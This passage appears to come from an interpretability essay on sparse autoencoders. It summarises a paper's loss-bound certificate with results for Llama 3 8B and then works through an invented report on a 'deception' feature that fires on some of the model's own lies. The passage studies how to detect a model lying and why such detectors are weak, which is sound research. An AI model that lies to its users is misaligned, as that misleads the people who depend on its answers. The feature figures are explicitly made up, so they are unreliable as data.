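Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's activations to keep its predictions intact. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual and measure how well the model predicts text. Let $L(M)$ be the original model's average prediction loss on new text. They prove that

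$$L(M) \leq L(S) + \varepsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$L(S)$ is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only a pool of features seen in earlier text. $\varepsilon$ is the average change in loss that reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is the chance that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full theorem adds a margin for having tested only a limited sample.

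They call a certificate meaningful if the bound is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. The table gives results for four of the model's layers, without the margin for sample size. The last column shows how often the most likely next token stayed the same with the reconstruction.

| Layer | $L(S)$ | $\varepsilon$ | Bound | Same top token |
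|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

At layers 4 and 16, no amount of test data could make the certificate meaningful. It is meaningful at layer 30, but passing is still a weak standard because the reconstruction changes the top prediction a third of the time. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small. The researchers kept only the 64 strongest features on each token, regardless of the rule the SAE had originally used, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

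The certificate doesn't cover labels, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say. Someone could swap the labels "coffee" and "deception" without changing any number in the table. An average over ordinary web text also barely reflects rare concepts. If an SAE lost a concept that matters on one token in 100,000, and this added 5 bits on each such token, the average would rise by only 0.00005 bits. A good certificate is a reason to take a dictionary seriously, but each label still needs its own evidence.

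### Rewriting "deception feature"

A better label would report that evidence. The example below uses invented figures for an imaginary feature that an automatic labeller has called "deception". Following Šekrst and Geld's suggestion, the example describes when the feature fires separately from what it does.

| | Report |
|---|---|
| New label | Text about lying or trickery |
| Dictionary | Feature 4,127 of 65,536 in one SAE at layer 20. Three of four SAEs trained with other seeds had a close match. |
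| Threshold | Counts as firing when activation is above 2 |
| **When it fires** | |
| Passages about deception | 850 of 1,000 |
| Other passages, chosen at random | 150 of 30,000 |
| The model's lies, without instructions to lie | 40 of 100 |
| The model's honest answers about deception | 60 of 200 |
| The model's other honest answers | 40 of 9,800 |
| **What it does** | |
| Steering, strengths 1 to 4 | More trickery in stories, with no clear change in how often the model lies. Random directions of the same size have neither effect. |
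| Steering, above strength 6 | Incoherent text |
| Ablation | The model lies on 31 of 100 prompts, compared with 33 without ablation. |
| **Not tested** | Languages other than English, other layers, long conversations, and whether narrower features fire on the lies this one misses |

The feature is good at finding passages about deception but poor at telling the model's lies from its honest answers on the same subject. It fires on 40% of the lies and 30% of those honest answers. Across all 10,000 honest answers, it fires on 1%. If 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie, only about 4% of the answers it fires on will be lies.

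The ablation used only 100 prompts and could easily have missed a real fall of ten percentage points, so it doesn't rule out that the feature contributes to lying. Readers can tell from the details in the report that this question is still open, which they couldn't tell from the one-word label.

Researchers can't do this much work for every feature in a dictionary of millions, but they can do it for the few that an audit's conclusions depend on.
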